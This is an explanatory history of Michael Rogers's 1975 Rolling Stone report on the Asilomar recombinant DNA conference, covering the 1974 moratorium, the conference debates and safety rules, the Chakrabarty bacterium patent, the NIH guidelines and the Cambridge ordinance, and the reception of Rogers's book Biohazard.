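# Michael Rogers's "The Pandora's Box Congress" and the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA

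## Gene splicing, the 1974 moratorium and the reporter

"The Pandora's Box Congress" is an article by the American journalist Michael Rogers in Rolling Stone no. 189, dated 19 June 1975. It is an eyewitness report of the Asilomar conference, held in Pacific Grove, California, in February 1975, where about 140 scientists, most of them molecular biologists, drew up safety rules for their own experiments in joining DNA from different organisms. The scientists had paused some of these experiments the previous summer because nobody knew how dangerous they were. Rogers attended as a reporter and had no experiments of his own at stake. The conference has since become a standard example of self-regulation by scientists, and it often comes up in arguments about governing artificial intelligence.

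### Cutting, joining and copying DNA

A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually carries the instructions for one protein. DNA has two strands, and their links, called bases, pair in a fixed way, so either strand determines the other. Scientists make recombinant DNA in the laboratory by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms.

Gene splicing starts with restriction enzymes, bacterial proteins that cut DNA only where a particular short sequence of bases occurs. In 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated one called EcoRI. It proved very convenient because it cuts the two strands at slightly offset points, leaving a short single-stranded tail on each end. Since EcoRI always cuts at the same sequence, any two of these tails can pair, whether the DNA came from a virus, a bacterium or a frog. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene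 Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, credits Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, and her colleague Ronald Davis with seeing that two kinds of DNA could therefore be joined by cutting both with EcoRI, mixing them so that their tails pair, and sealing the joints with a second enzyme, ligase.

A single molecule of DNA is of little use, and a cell does not usually copy a loose fragment. The experimenter therefore splices the fragment into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that is separate from the bacterial chromosome and replicates on its own. Plasmids often carry genes for antibiotic resistance, so the experimenter can select the bacteria that took up the plasmid by treating the culture with the antibiotic, which kills the rest.

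The ring then goes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which copies it as the culture grows. A single *E. coli*, kept warm and fed, can become 100 billion in a day, according to a 1977 television documentary excerpted in Distillations' *Science, Interrupted* (2025), a podcast from the Science History Institute. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, an article for lay readers, Cohen, one of the inventors of the method, called the joined molecules "DNA chimeras", after the monster with a lion's head, a goat's body and a serpent's tail.

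*E. coli* also lives in the human gut. Laboratories used a strain called K-12, which came from a Stanford Hospital patient in the 1920s. In 1974 biologists had not agreed on how well it could still survive in people or pass its plasmids to other bacteria there.

### From one student's plan to a worldwide pause

Mertz had joined the laboratory of Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, in December 1970. Berg wanted to use SV40, a monkey virus, to carry a bacterial gene into mammalian cells. Mertz planned instead to put SV40 genes into *E. coli* and let the bacteria copy them, which would give her enough material to study how the genes work and what part they play in tumours. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. It had also contaminated some early lots of polio vaccine. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former director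 of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), reports that by 1973 virologists had found no sign of extra cancer among several million recipients, though they wanted a fuller search.

In June 1971 Mertz took a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island and described the plan to the class. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, feared that bacteria carrying a tumour virus's genes might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread a cancer risk from person to person. He telephoned Berg on 28 June and urged him to stop. Berg later said he was surprised and then outraged. But he consulted NIH virologists and others, and could not convince himself that the risk was zero. He said afterwards that he would have taken the risk if it had been his alone, but he doubted that he had the right to take it for everyone who worked near him.

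Accounts differ slightly on when Berg called off the experiment. Fredrickson says the autumn of 1971, Yi says the winter and Distillations says December, though all three could be describing the same decision. Mertz's role is less clear. Yi, drawing on a 1977 interview with her, writes that Mertz told Berg she would drop the project because she was uneasy about genetic engineering as a whole. Nearly half a century later, Mertz told Distillations that other people had halted a project she thought was good, and that she had been too junior to object. The earlier interview probably deserves more weight, though she could easily have felt both.

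Berg's colleague David Jackson joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube in October 1971. Berg gave up only the last step, and nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid into a living cell. In June 1972 Mertz made the same sort of hybrid by the new EcoRI method. When someone asked her at a meeting that August whether she had tried it in *E. coli*, she said she had sterilised it in an autoclave instead.

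By then, one laboratory holding back made little difference, because splicing had become much easier. The old method needed six enzymes, and Mertz doubted that anyone outside Stanford had them all. She thought a bright high-school student might manage the new method, which needed only two. Stanley Cohen, who studied antibiotic resistance in another Stanford department, met Boyer at a plasmid conference in Honolulu in November 1972, and the two sketched out a collaboration on napkins in a delicatessen. By March 1973 they had joined two plasmids with different resistance genes, and *E. coli* was copying the combined plasmid. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) quotes Berg as saying that this "made it possible for anybody to do anything."

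Boyer described the experiment in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a week-long research meeting in New Hampshire. (Time's *Doomsday* attributes the talk to Cohen, but Boyer's recollection and the histories contradict this, and Cohen had wanted to say nothing until they published.) Later that day, two researchers from Cambridge, England, asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The discussion got about half an hour on the final morning. The participants who were still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences and its Institute of Medicine, and to publish the letter. Singer and Söll sent it in July, and Science printed it in September. In it, they warned of "new kinds of hybrid plasmids or viruses, with biological activity of unpredictable nature", and asked for a committee to study the problem.

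The Academy turned to Berg at Singer's suggestion. Meanwhile, John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had gone to Cohen and Boyer without telling Berg, and by October 1973 the three had gotten *E. coli* to copy DNA from an African clawed frog. Researchers were also calling Berg to ask for materials and describing what he called "some kind of horror experiment." When he asked about the danger, he found that they had not thought about it.

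Berg and six colleagues, among them James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, met at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April 1974. Their conclusions became the Berg letter, which they released at a press conference on 18 July and published in Science, Nature and the Academy's Proceedings. Eleven people signed it. Fredrickson takes his explanation of the extra names from the journalist John Lear. In Lear's account, Cohen discovered that the committee included no plasmid specialist, feared that it would single out his field and threatened to write his own letter, so Berg asked him to sign this one.

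The signers asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment, until somebody had assessed the hazards better or found a way to keep the molecules from spreading:

- making new self-replicating plasmids that would give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to form a toxin, where the strain did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

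They asked colleagues only to "carefully weigh" whether to do experiments like Morrow's, which link ordinary animal DNA to a plasmid. They wanted the NIH to set up an advisory committee and write guidelines, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975, which became the Asilomar conference.

The pause came to be known as the moratorium, though the signers never used the word. The zoologist Matthew Cobb, whom Distillations interviewed, traces it to the debates over atomic weapons. The letter carried no penalties, but Cobb says it worked because the field was small and the signers knew nearly everyone in it. That is surely part of the reason, but funding helped too, at least in France, where the state research agency applied the same limits when it reviewed grants that summer. Some scientists went further than Berg had asked. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama sent the signers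 a 16-page memorandum giving up experiments he had already started and arguing for tighter restrictions. Others resented the letter. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, read it in Nature, where a missing word made it appear to ban his life's work. He wrote to the journal that he wished the Americans had put their case "less pompously".

### Sixteen reporters and one condition

The Berg letter brought a dispute among specialists into the news. Victor McElheny of The New York Times had learned of the technique only in April 1974, when scientists he had called about another story happened to tell him about it. His first article, that May, covered its promise for farming and medicine. His second appeared in July, on the day of the press conference, under the headline "Genetic Tests Renounced Over Possible Hazards".

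Berg had held a smaller meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses at the same conference centre in January 1973, and nobody had tried to invite the press. In 1975 journalists asked to come, by Cobb's account, and the organisers let in a limited number. There were almost certainly 16, although Time says 18. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, gives the number as 16 on the tape of the opening session, and Fredrickson prints 16 names with their employers. Eight worked for daily newspapers, six for scientific or medical journals and science magazines, one for the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation, and one, Rogers, for Rolling Stone.

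All sixteen reporters agreed to file nothing until the conference was over, but nobody had thought about tape recorders. When the reporters set up their microphones on the first morning, McElheny remembers a "frozen moment of horror" among the scientists. After some discussion, the meeting allowed the press to record the sessions to help them write their stories, but not to broadcast the recordings. The organisers were taping the sessions for an archive anyway. Any speaker could ask for the machine to be stopped, but none did. The official tapes survive in the Academy's archives, so Rogers's dialogue can be checked against them.

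Stanford had applied for a patent on the Cohen–Boyer method in November 1974. Berg found out a few weeks before the conference and was furious, but Cobb says virtually nobody else there knew. Cobb thinks a single hostile article about the application could have made the meeting fail.

Rogers was an unusual choice for this company, but he was older and more experienced than the usual story suggests. He had graduated from Stanford in 1972, in creative writing with a minor in physics, according to his Authors Guild profile. *Rogers, Michael*, in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, gives his date of birth as 29 November 1950, which makes him 24 at the conference. Distillations describes him as 22 and just out of college, probably by confusion with his age when the publisher Knopf bought his first novel, *Mindfogger*. He had turned down an internship at the chipmaker Intel to write for Rolling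 Stone, where he began with film and rock stars. Jann Wenner, the magazine's owner, wanted it to cover more than music, and made Rogers the science writer after learning that he had studied physics. Rogers says he protested, and that Wenner replied, "anyone can interview Stevie Nicks, but only you can explain recombinant DNA," though the wording may have improved in fifty years of retelling. In 1974, the year before the conference, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave Rogers one of its science-writing awards.

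The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), a review of the book Rogers later made from his reporting, describes him struggling through genetics textbooks while other journalists read wire-service releases. The contrast is rather unfair to the others. McElheny had covered science since the 1950s, and Nicholas Wade had written about the hazards of microbiology for Science in 1973. Rogers recalls that the other journalists at Asilomar all seemed to be established science writers, and that he was not one.

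Rogers had the advantage of more time than the daily reporters, who were barred from filing during the conference. They sat through three and a half days of talks on plasmids and viruses, then had to tell readers at once what the scientists had decided. Fredrickson describes their coverage as mostly respectful, while Time describes an eruption of scare headlines in the newspapers. The two may be describing different people, since Fredrickson means the reporters who attended and Time means the press at large. The vote was sixteen weeks old by the date on Rogers's issue of Rolling Stone, so he could not have presented the result as news. He had nine pages, broken up by advertisements, and could use them to describe how the scientists behaved while they were deciding.

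The magazine's name also helped. Rogers says that few people at the conference were under 35, but that those few talked to him readily. Older scientists were warier, and he included this in the article. The article describes one unnamed man hiding from a photographer behind his hat, like a newly arrested mobster. In an oral history years later, Stanley Cohen said that he was the man, that he had been on edge all week and had not wanted to talk to the press, and that the description had affected him.

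## What Rogers reported from Asilomar

The conference met in a chapel beside the Pacific. In *The Pandora's Box Congress*, Rogers (1975) described scientists sitting in a house of worship, next to the ocean where life began, and discussing how to alter living things. He then undercut the symbolism: "rarely does one find one's metaphors so apt or so cheap." Alexis Pedrick, who quotes the line on Distillations, credits him with details that no other reporter had. In 2025 Rogers was still recalling such details, including a scientist who balked at sharing a room until his room-mate turned out to be an insomniac, and raccoons whose screams woke people at night.

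MIT OpenCourseWare's *Genetic Engineering* (2009), a reading guide for a bioethics course, recommends the article for its photographs and its portraits of Watson, Baltimore and Berg. Rogers later collected his Rolling Stone pieces in *Biohazard*. Fredrickson takes Rogers's conference dialogue from that book, where Rogers may have changed some of the 1975 wording.

### Three panels and a quarrel about numbers

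Berg's committee had asked three working groups to propose rules. Richard Novick's group dealt with plasmids and with phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. It wrote a long, cautious report that sorted experiments into many classes.

Aaron Shatkin's group, on animal viruses, had misread the timetable and arrived on Sunday night with no draft, so its members wrote one after dinner. They thought most experiments could go ahead under the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, would not sign. He wrote a page of his own, asking everyone to wait for safer vectors (the plasmids or viruses that carry added DNA into a host cell). A day later the whole group signed an amended version that was somewhat closer to his position.

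Donald Brown's group had the hardest job, because it dealt with DNA from animals and plants. It saw three ways in which such DNA might do harm:

- a gene might work inside the bacterium and make a poison;
- the new DNA might make the bacterium more virulent, or let it live in new places;
- the DNA might get into a plant or animal and change its cells.

The group was most worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher chops up all of an organism's DNA and clones the pieces without knowing what genes they carry. It put all of these experiments in its highest hazard class. Few laboratories had the facilities for that class, and the researchers who would need them were dismayed.

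Novick presented his report on Tuesday morning, and Rogers recorded the reaction. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that the proposals would end up "crystallizing into legislation". Anderson, the British expert on gut infections, demanded a show of hands from panel members who had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics. They sheepishly admitted that they had little experience, and he went on to criticise their grammar. Watson then called for an end to the moratorium without the panel's restrictions. Maxine Singer immediately stood and asked what had changed in six months to make him abandon a moratorium he had helped to start.

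A tape that David Perlman of the San Francisco Chronicle made of the sessions supports Rogers's account of this last exchange. On it, Singer asks Watson "what has changed between last July and now." Rogers's wording differs, but the meaning is the same. The Distillations podcast places the question on Wednesday. Fredrickson places it on Tuesday, which seems more likely because Watson was attacking Novick's report. The podcast's producers found no answer from Watson on the tapes.

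In the summary of McElheny, the New York Times reporter, Watson refused to let rules put him out of business when nobody could quantify the risks. Watson had a point, because the groups were ranking hazards that nobody had observed, and Fredrickson says that Brown's group arbitrarily matched its containment conditions to its hazard classes. The rules would also delay the experiments most likely to settle the question. In the preface to a later memoir, Fredrickson complained that the Asilomar rules had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks."

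Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, gave the reply that Rogers seems to have admired most. He asked whether anyone in the audience believed that the work carried "absolutely no hazard", and paused. This was effective, but it did not fully answer Watson, because a nonzero risk is a reason to take some precaution but does not establish how much, such as whether a mouse gene needs gloves or an air lock.

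### Brenner, Watson, Berg and Baltimore

Rogers called Brenner "the single most forceful presence at Asilomar", and Fredrickson notes that several later writers agreed. On Tuesday afternoon Brenner led the session on biological containment. He wanted bacteria and vectors that would almost certainly die at once if they escaped, or at least could not grow. The idea was not new, but it gave the scientists a technical problem they knew how to work on. A group of phage specialists stayed up that night and had a design for a safer vector by morning. Cohen was less impressed, and the tape records him comparing the talk of safer vectors to waiting for the Messiah.

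Accounts of the meeting portray Watson as its chief heckler. He was interested enough in Rogers's account to keep the article. The clipping is in his papers, in a file of correspondence with Rogers from 1975 and 1976 (Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Archives, *Rogers, Michael (Rolling Stone)*, 1975).

Rogers told Distillations that Berg was the perfect chairman, well respected and clean-cut, and that he ran things casually. Fredrickson also describes him avoiding formal votes and trying to gauge the mood of the room. But Rogers also remembers Berg moving on as fast as he could despite objections from the floor, and Anderson complained on tape that the organisers were "forcing the pace".

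In his opening remarks, Baltimore put a different kind of pressure on the meeting by warning that if it could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. He also asked speakers not to simplify their talks for any laymen in the audience. That made it easy for the scientists to give ordinary research talks, and they did so for much of the first two days.

### The lawyers on Wednesday night

Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, had arranged a legal panel for Wednesday after dinner. He began with compliments. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, then asked why the scientists had spent so much time on sessions that had little to do with their task. He told them that choosing an acceptable level of risk was an ethical judgment, and that their expertise did not qualify them to make it alone. He said they could not appeal to academic freedom either,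 because freedom of thought does not include freedom to injure other people.

Roger Dworkin of Indiana University discussed legal liability for accidents. An injured person could sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. In some cases the law imposes strict liability, under which even a careful defendant has to pay. Dworkin warned that a researcher and a university could both face a multi-million-dollar claim, decided by jurors chosen because they were "experts in nothing". He added that federal law required employers to keep workplaces free from hazards, not just reasonably free, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have final authority over recombinant DNA.

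Rogers recalled in 2025 that the room went very quiet, and that the lawyers "completely shattered" the meeting's isolation. Fredrickson's account supports him on the lawyers' effect. The Secretary of Labor kept coming up in discussion for the rest of the evening, and the organisers realised that whatever they wrote that night would have to be definitive.

But the isolation had not been quite so complete. Berg had announced the panel on Monday morning, and after lunch that day Harold Green, a Washington lawyer, had told the conference that government would ultimately decide public policy on the research. By Wednesday, then, the scientists had already heard the political warning, though the prospect of being sued was new.

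The shock was also partly planned. Capron told Distillations that the Singers took him aside around dinner time on Tuesday and asked him to shake things up, because the scientists were not facing the question they had come to discuss.

### The last night and the vote

Berg, Baltimore, Brenner, Maxine Singer and Richard Roblin, a Harvard microbiologist, worked through the night on a provisional statement in six sections. Everyone had a copy when the final session opened at 8:30 on Thursday morning. The conference had to leave the site by noon.

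The session began badly, with people asking how they could change the wording and whether they would vote on each paragraph. Berg wanted something less formal, but Brenner suggested testing a single sentence: "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." An overwhelming majority raised their hands, and the mood lifted until the discussion reached the containment levels for particular experiments. Members of the working groups then found that the committee had altered their proposals, and one protested that his group's statement had "been prostituted".

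As the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested loudly that he could not support something without seeing its wording. Nearly everyone else voted in favour.

Fredrickson used Rogers's book, another history and his own inquiries among the participants to work out who had voted against. One participant counted about four hands. Lederberg, Watson and Cohen were three of them. Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later said that they had also voted against. That makes five, which fits Kourilsky's estimate of "four or five".

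The vote count makes the agreement look firmer than it was. Anderson thought most of the people in the room should not have been judging infectious organisms. But he told Fredrickson in 1990 that he had voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative. Perlman wondered on his own tape whether all science policy was made this way, and concluded that scientists were no better at it than anyone else.

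### What they agreed

The organisers revised their text over the next two months, and *Science* printed the final version on 6 June, thirteen days before the date on Rogers's issue. A working draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, with handwritten comments, sets out four levels of containment, each including the precautions of the ones before it. The main rule was to match the containment to the estimated risk.

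| Level | Expected hazard | Physical containment | Biological containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Little, and researchers can reasonably assess it | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | None required |
| Low | A new kind of organism, but probably no more harmful than its host | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray | Required for some experiments |
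| Moderate | A significant chance of causing disease or ecological disruption | Gloves; transfers inside cabinets; filters on drains and vacuum lines; negative air pressure | Host and vector much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
| High | Possibly severe | Air locks; showers and changes of clothing; treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested host and vector that can grow only in the laboratory |

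Even the modest rules required researchers to change their habits. At the time, they often sucked cultures up a glass tube by mouth, with only a cotton plug as a barrier.

Mertz's abandoned experiment is a good test of the scheme. She had planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, into *E. coli*. A researcher with the same plan in the spring of 1975 would first have looked up where the DNA came from. The draft assigned the moderate level to any experiment that joined a viral genome to a bacterial vector and grew it in bacteria. The researcher would therefore have needed gloves, cabinets, filters and a room under negative pressure.

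The biological requirement was harder to meet. The host and vector had to be weakened, and the organisers expected suitable ones only "in the near future", so the researcher would probably have had to wait. One alternative was to use a purified piece of SV40 DNA that the researcher could show played no part in turning cells cancerous. That piece could go into an existing vector in the same moderate-level laboratory.

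So the conference did not rule out the plan that had alarmed Pollack in 1971. The draft advised against only three kinds of experiment with the containment then available: cloning DNA from highly dangerous disease organisms, cloning genes for toxins, and very large-scale work with recombinant DNA that could make harmful products.

The scheme was also softer than the one proposed by Brown's group, which had put all shotgun experiments in its highest class. The draft put random DNA from mammals and birds at the moderate level, and most random DNA from frogs, insects and other simpler organisms at the low level, in both cases with the safest host and vector available. In effect, the organisers let researchers use weakened bacteria instead of air locks. That made far more work possible, but nobody had yet tested the bacteria, so the draft required investigators to test them rigorously before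 relying on them.

### Why they agreed

The MIT guide asks students what finally led the scientists to restrict their own work. Rogers told Distillations that they worried for most of the week about whose research would suffer, and became concerned about the public's reaction only near the end. Fredrickson also describes self-interest among the specialists in plasmids, phages, viruses and animal cells, who each suspected that strangers would restrict their field.

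*Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes researchers who were also terrified that they might create diseases by accident, which was certainly true of some. Lewis held out for stricter rules against the mood of the meeting, and Fredrickson counts Curtiss, Stanley Falkow and Robert Sinsheimer among the other cautious voices. But Capron, who eavesdropped near the only payphone, heard scientists telling their laboratories about the exciting things they had just learned and how soon they could get started. He heard hardly any general talk of limits.

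The threat of outside control probably turned these separate worries into an agreement. On Tuesday Lederberg had raised the danger of legislation, and after Wednesday night everyone had lawsuits to think about too. Fredrickson adds pride, a motive that Rogers's later remarks leave out. He writes that after the lawyers had spoken, the scientists united to show the world that they could finish what they had begun.

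The draft *Summary Statement* gives only the respectable reason for caution, that no one knew much about the hazards. It doesn't mention lawsuits, Congress or careers, which is unsurprising in a document meant to justify safety rules. Rogers and the tapes are therefore better sources on why a divided meeting agreed by lunchtime.

### What the agenda left out

At the start of the conference, Baltimore ruled out discussion of medical applications (including the possibility of altering human genes), commercial applications and biological weapons. Berg later defended the choice as deliberate, saying that there was too little time and that such uses were too speculative in 1975 to debate before the immediate risks to health. The lack of time is a convincing reason, given how the meeting ended, but calling the uses speculative is less convincing for commerce, since Stanford had already applied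 for its patent.

On Wednesday the organisers handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate this work wisely alone, and asked for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say. It compared the meeting to asking the tobacco industry to limit the manufacture of cigarettes. The conference never formally discussed the letter. Jonathan Beckwith, one of its signers, had turned down an invitation because he did not want to be the only person there who thought the work should stop.

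Rogers noticed how closed the meeting was, and in 2025 he called it "a little bubble", but it is less clear whether he saw the narrow agenda as a fault at the time. The passages that Fredrickson and Distillations quote from him don't deal with Baltimore's exclusions. The Harvard Crimson's reviewer complained that he didn't tackle the ethics of the decision-making until the last chapter of *Biohazard*.

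Rogers may have addressed the missing subjects through his imagery instead. The MIT guide asks whether his writing is realistic or goes "over the top" with religious discussions, scientists as gods and the Garden of Eden. The Crimson's reviewer similarly complained that the collected articles relied too often on "climactic metaphors". The criticism has some merit, because the scientists spent much of the week on plasmids and enzymes, and the rules they agreed on are largely about gloves, drains and weak bacteria.

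Rogers's religious imagery seems a fair record of how some of the participants talked and felt. Cohen had talked about the Messiah, and Rogers remembers another scientist complaining that they faced enormous problems with "no goddamn Moses in sight." Sinsheimer, a biologist who was there, later told Time that biologists had become custodians of "great and terrible power."

The imagery of Eden, Pandora and the scientist as god fits what the scientists decided less well. Adam and Eve cannot return to the garden, and Pandora cannot put the evils back in the box. The scientists did fear irreversible harm, because nobody could call back an escaped organism once it had begun to spread. Yet the rules they wrote were provisional, strict at first and open to change as they learned more. The image of the scientist as god has little to do with laboratory accidents and belongs to the debate about redesigning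 living things, including people, which Baltimore had excluded from the discussion on the first morning.

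## From the article to the book Biohazard, 1976 to today

Baltimore had kept commercial uses off the agenda at Asilomar, but by the end of the year Rogers was writing about one. In *The Frankenstein Patent*, Rogers (1976) reported from Schenectady, New York, where General Electric was trying to patent a living bacterium that ate oil. Rolling Stone published the article on 1 January 1976. His book *Biohazard* came out in 1977, after the argument about safety had spread from scientific meetings to city councils and Congress.

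### A patent on a bacterium

*Pseudomonas* is a genus of bacteria common in soil and water, and some strains can digest parts of crude oil. No natural strain digests all of it, and a mixture of strains works poorly because they compete. Ananda Chakrabarty, a General Electric researcher, had learned that the genes for digesting oil are on plasmids, not on the main chromosome. With the help of irradiation, he moved four of these plasmids into a single cell and got a bacterium that could break down most of the hydrocarbons in crude oil and pass this ability to its descendants. Rogers wrote that this work had milder implications than the splicing experiments that had worried Berg.

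The Patent Office had granted a patent on the process in the spring of 1974 but refused one on the bacterium, and General Electric had appealed. The precedents were old and unclear. An inventor could patent some hybrid plants, and a lawyer involved in the case said the company had briefly considered calling the bacterium a plant.

Rogers noticed that General Electric had to present the bacterium as a new strain to get the patent, but would probably say that it hardly differed from natural strains when seeking permission to put it on an oil spill.

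The existing rules were also inadequate for assessing environmental risk. The Environmental Protection Agency checked oil-eating products for disease-causing organisms, and about half of the microbes it first reviewed would have failed. General Electric's strain would probably pass, but a researcher at the agency told Rogers that its procedures could not determine a modified organism's long-term effects on the environment. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, reports that someone at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar asked whether the agency had a framework for measuring the environmental risks of genetically modified organisms, and that the answer was still no.

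Despite his sinister title, Rogers had mixed views of the patent. He thought anyone setting legal precedents on new forms of life needed to be extremely careful. But he also saw that without patents, companies might keep their microbes as trade secrets, like a cola recipe, and that secrecy might matter much more with living things.

In June 1980 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four for Chakrabarty. The majority held that the law distinguished between products of nature and things that people make, rather than between living and inanimate things. The People's Business Commission, a campaign group, had warned the court about the dangers of genetic engineering, and the majority replied that such warnings were a matter for Congress and the executive. Rogers had guessed that a precedent might be named after the bacterium, but the case, *Diamond v. Chakrabarty*, carries the name of its maker.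 He had also reported doubts that microbes would be much use against oil spills, and General Electric never marketed the bacterium.

### The NIH guidelines and the Cambridge dispute

When the patent article appeared, an NIH committee was still turning the Asilomar statement into rules. Park and Thacher (1977), in *Dealing With Experts*, complained that most of its members already used recombinant DNA methods or planned to. They were hardly neutral, since they belonged to Science for the People, whose open letter at Asilomar had asked for a longer moratorium. But reporting in The Harvard Crimson supports their complaint. The committee had one non-scientist among its 16 members, and David Hogness of Stanford, who did recombinant DNA research himself, led the subcommittee that drafted the guidelines. Jonathan King of Science for the People compared this to letting the chairman of General Motors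 write the rules for safety belts.

The NIH issued the guidelines in June 1976. They kept four levels of physical containment, now called P1 to P4, but applied only to research the NIH funded, so a drug company spending its own money could ignore them. On the day they came out, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015), the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a heated, televised meeting about banning recombinant DNA research altogether. A ban would have covered Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

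The immediate cause was Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory, the second-highest level of containment. Barbara Ackerman, a city councillor, went to a quiet meeting a Harvard committee had called to discuss it, and a local alternative newspaper made the plan its lead story. Hundreds of people came to the council's hearings. The council stopped P3 and P4 work for six months and had the city manager choose a review board of residents with no stake in the research. The board included a nurse, a social worker, two physicians, a saleswoman, a homemaker and an engineer. Over more than four months, it heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, prominent supporters of the research, laboratory technicians and critics.

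Capron, the law professor, had told the Asilomar conference that scientists had no special authority to decide what risk was acceptable. The Cambridge board was probably the best early test of that argument. It let the research go ahead, but under stricter conditions than the NIH required, including monitoring for escaped organisms, local health studies and a city-wide safety committee. It also asked the federal government to extend the NIH guidelines to industry. The city wrote the board's recommendations into an ordinance.

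The citizens came fairly close to the scientists on which experiments to allow, but disagreed with them about who should decide. Sheldon Krimsky, a member of the board, called its report a statement against "elitism and self-regulation". Park and Thacher were pleased that non-experts had managed to judge experts, though they doubted that other cities could count on finding an equally independent board. They also regretted that the board had kept to its narrow assignment of immediate health and safety, and had not asked who stood to gain from genetic engineering. David Baltimore had set a similar limit on the discussion at Asilomar.

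By 1977 Congress was considering several bills to regulate the research. Some scientists and drug companies who had opposed any legal controls now wanted a federal law, because it might protect them from more disputes like the one in Cambridge. Others had decided that the alarm was a mistake. The public warnings had begun at a Gordon Conference in 1973, and in June 1977 most of the molecular biologists at another conference in the series declared that those warnings had exaggerated the hazards. That autumn Senator Edward Kennedy withdrew support from his own bill, and Congress never passed a law on the subject. The NIH relaxed its guidelines over the following years as laboratories gained experience and the feared dangers did not appear.

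### What Biohazard added

Knopf published Rogers's *Biohazard* in 1977, during this change of mood. The subtitle of the 209-page book describes its subject as "the Most Promising (And Most Threatening) Scientific Research Ever Undertaken". The book brings together his Rolling Stone articles and follows the controversy beyond Asilomar, including efforts by some Harvard scientists, particularly Charles Thomas of the Medical School, to weaken restrictions in their own fields.

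The book also covers a good deal of history, going back to Friedrich Miescher, who extracted what we now call DNA from pus around 1870. It then describes Archibald Garrod's work on inherited disorders of metabolism, the bread-mould experiments in which George Beadle and Edward Tatum connected genes to enzymes, and the discovery by Oswald Avery's group that DNA could turn harmless pneumonia bacteria into lethal ones. The final chapter discusses the ethics of how scientists had been making decisions about the research.

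Two reviews of *Biohazard* in the autumn of 1977 disagreed about nearly everything in it. An unsigned review in The Harvard Crimson called the book short-sighted. Peter Medawar, a British immunologist and Nobel laureate, reviewed it in The New York Review of Books alongside books on the same subject by Nicholas Wade and June Goodfield. He thought all three were good and free of sensationalism, if "a little breathy", but said none was definitive.

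Their sharpest disagreement was about how well Rogers explained the science. The Crimson's reviewer said that he left out necessary background and gave the wrong details, which would confuse ordinary readers without satisfying a scientist. Medawar, a scientist, wrote that Rogers explained the classical research "carefully and intelligibly". So the explanation did satisfy at least one scientist, but Medawar already knew the subject and was not the best judge of whether a beginner could follow it.

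Medawar and the Crimson's reviewer may also have been looking at different things. Medawar praised the history of discovery, while the reviewer wanted to understand the technique and its hazards, and complained that the book had no diagrams, photographs or glossary. *The Frankenstein Patent* gives some support to both. Rogers explains clearly why a mixture of oil-eating bacteria works badly and why plasmids matter. But he says little about how Chakrabarty combined the plasmids, beyond mentioning "some tricky laboratory work" that involved irradiation. A reader would learn what the bacterium could do, but could not work out how likely it was to do harm.

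The Crimson's reviewer also accused Rogers of portraying critics as "nameless clones of recently forgotten sixties radicals." If that is accurate, Rogers seriously misdescribed the opposition, which by 1977 included environmental groups, several university biologists, and Erwin Chargaff, whose chemistry had helped lead to the structure of DNA. Medawar made no such complaint, but this is only weak evidence in Rogers's favour, because Medawar himself had little patience with anxious laymen and wrote that the public deserved "nothing but contempt" for believing in mad scientists.

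The charge about money came with figures from unpublished NIH records, which listed $528,627 in NIH grants for recombinant DNA work held by Harvard researchers on 1 January 1977, and $1,439,676 held by Stanford's biochemists. It is a little harsh to blame Rogers for omitting unpublished figures from the year his book came out. The broader complaint, that he did not explain what regulation would do to researchers' careers, is more reasonable. Wallace Rowe, a member of the NIH committee, described the pressure on young molecular geneticists to do this research: "You're dead if you don't do it." Ursula Goodenough, a Harvard biologist, said she had dropped out of the controversy because she felt under pressure.

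The figures show that researchers had something to lose, but not that this determined what they thought. Berg, whose Stanford department had the larger sum, had called off his own experiment and then led the call for the moratorium. The reviewer also weakened the complaint slightly by acknowledging that Rogers had described the lobbying by Harvard scientists.

### Whether humans should direct evolution

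The Crimson's reviewer credited Rogers with noticing Sinsheimer, the California Institute of Technology biologist who had been among those urging caution at Asilomar. Rogers wrote that scientists now held the "reins of evolution". Sinsheimer saw the experiments as a possible prelude to redesigning plants, animals and eventually people, and asked, "Shall we take into our hands our own future evolution?"

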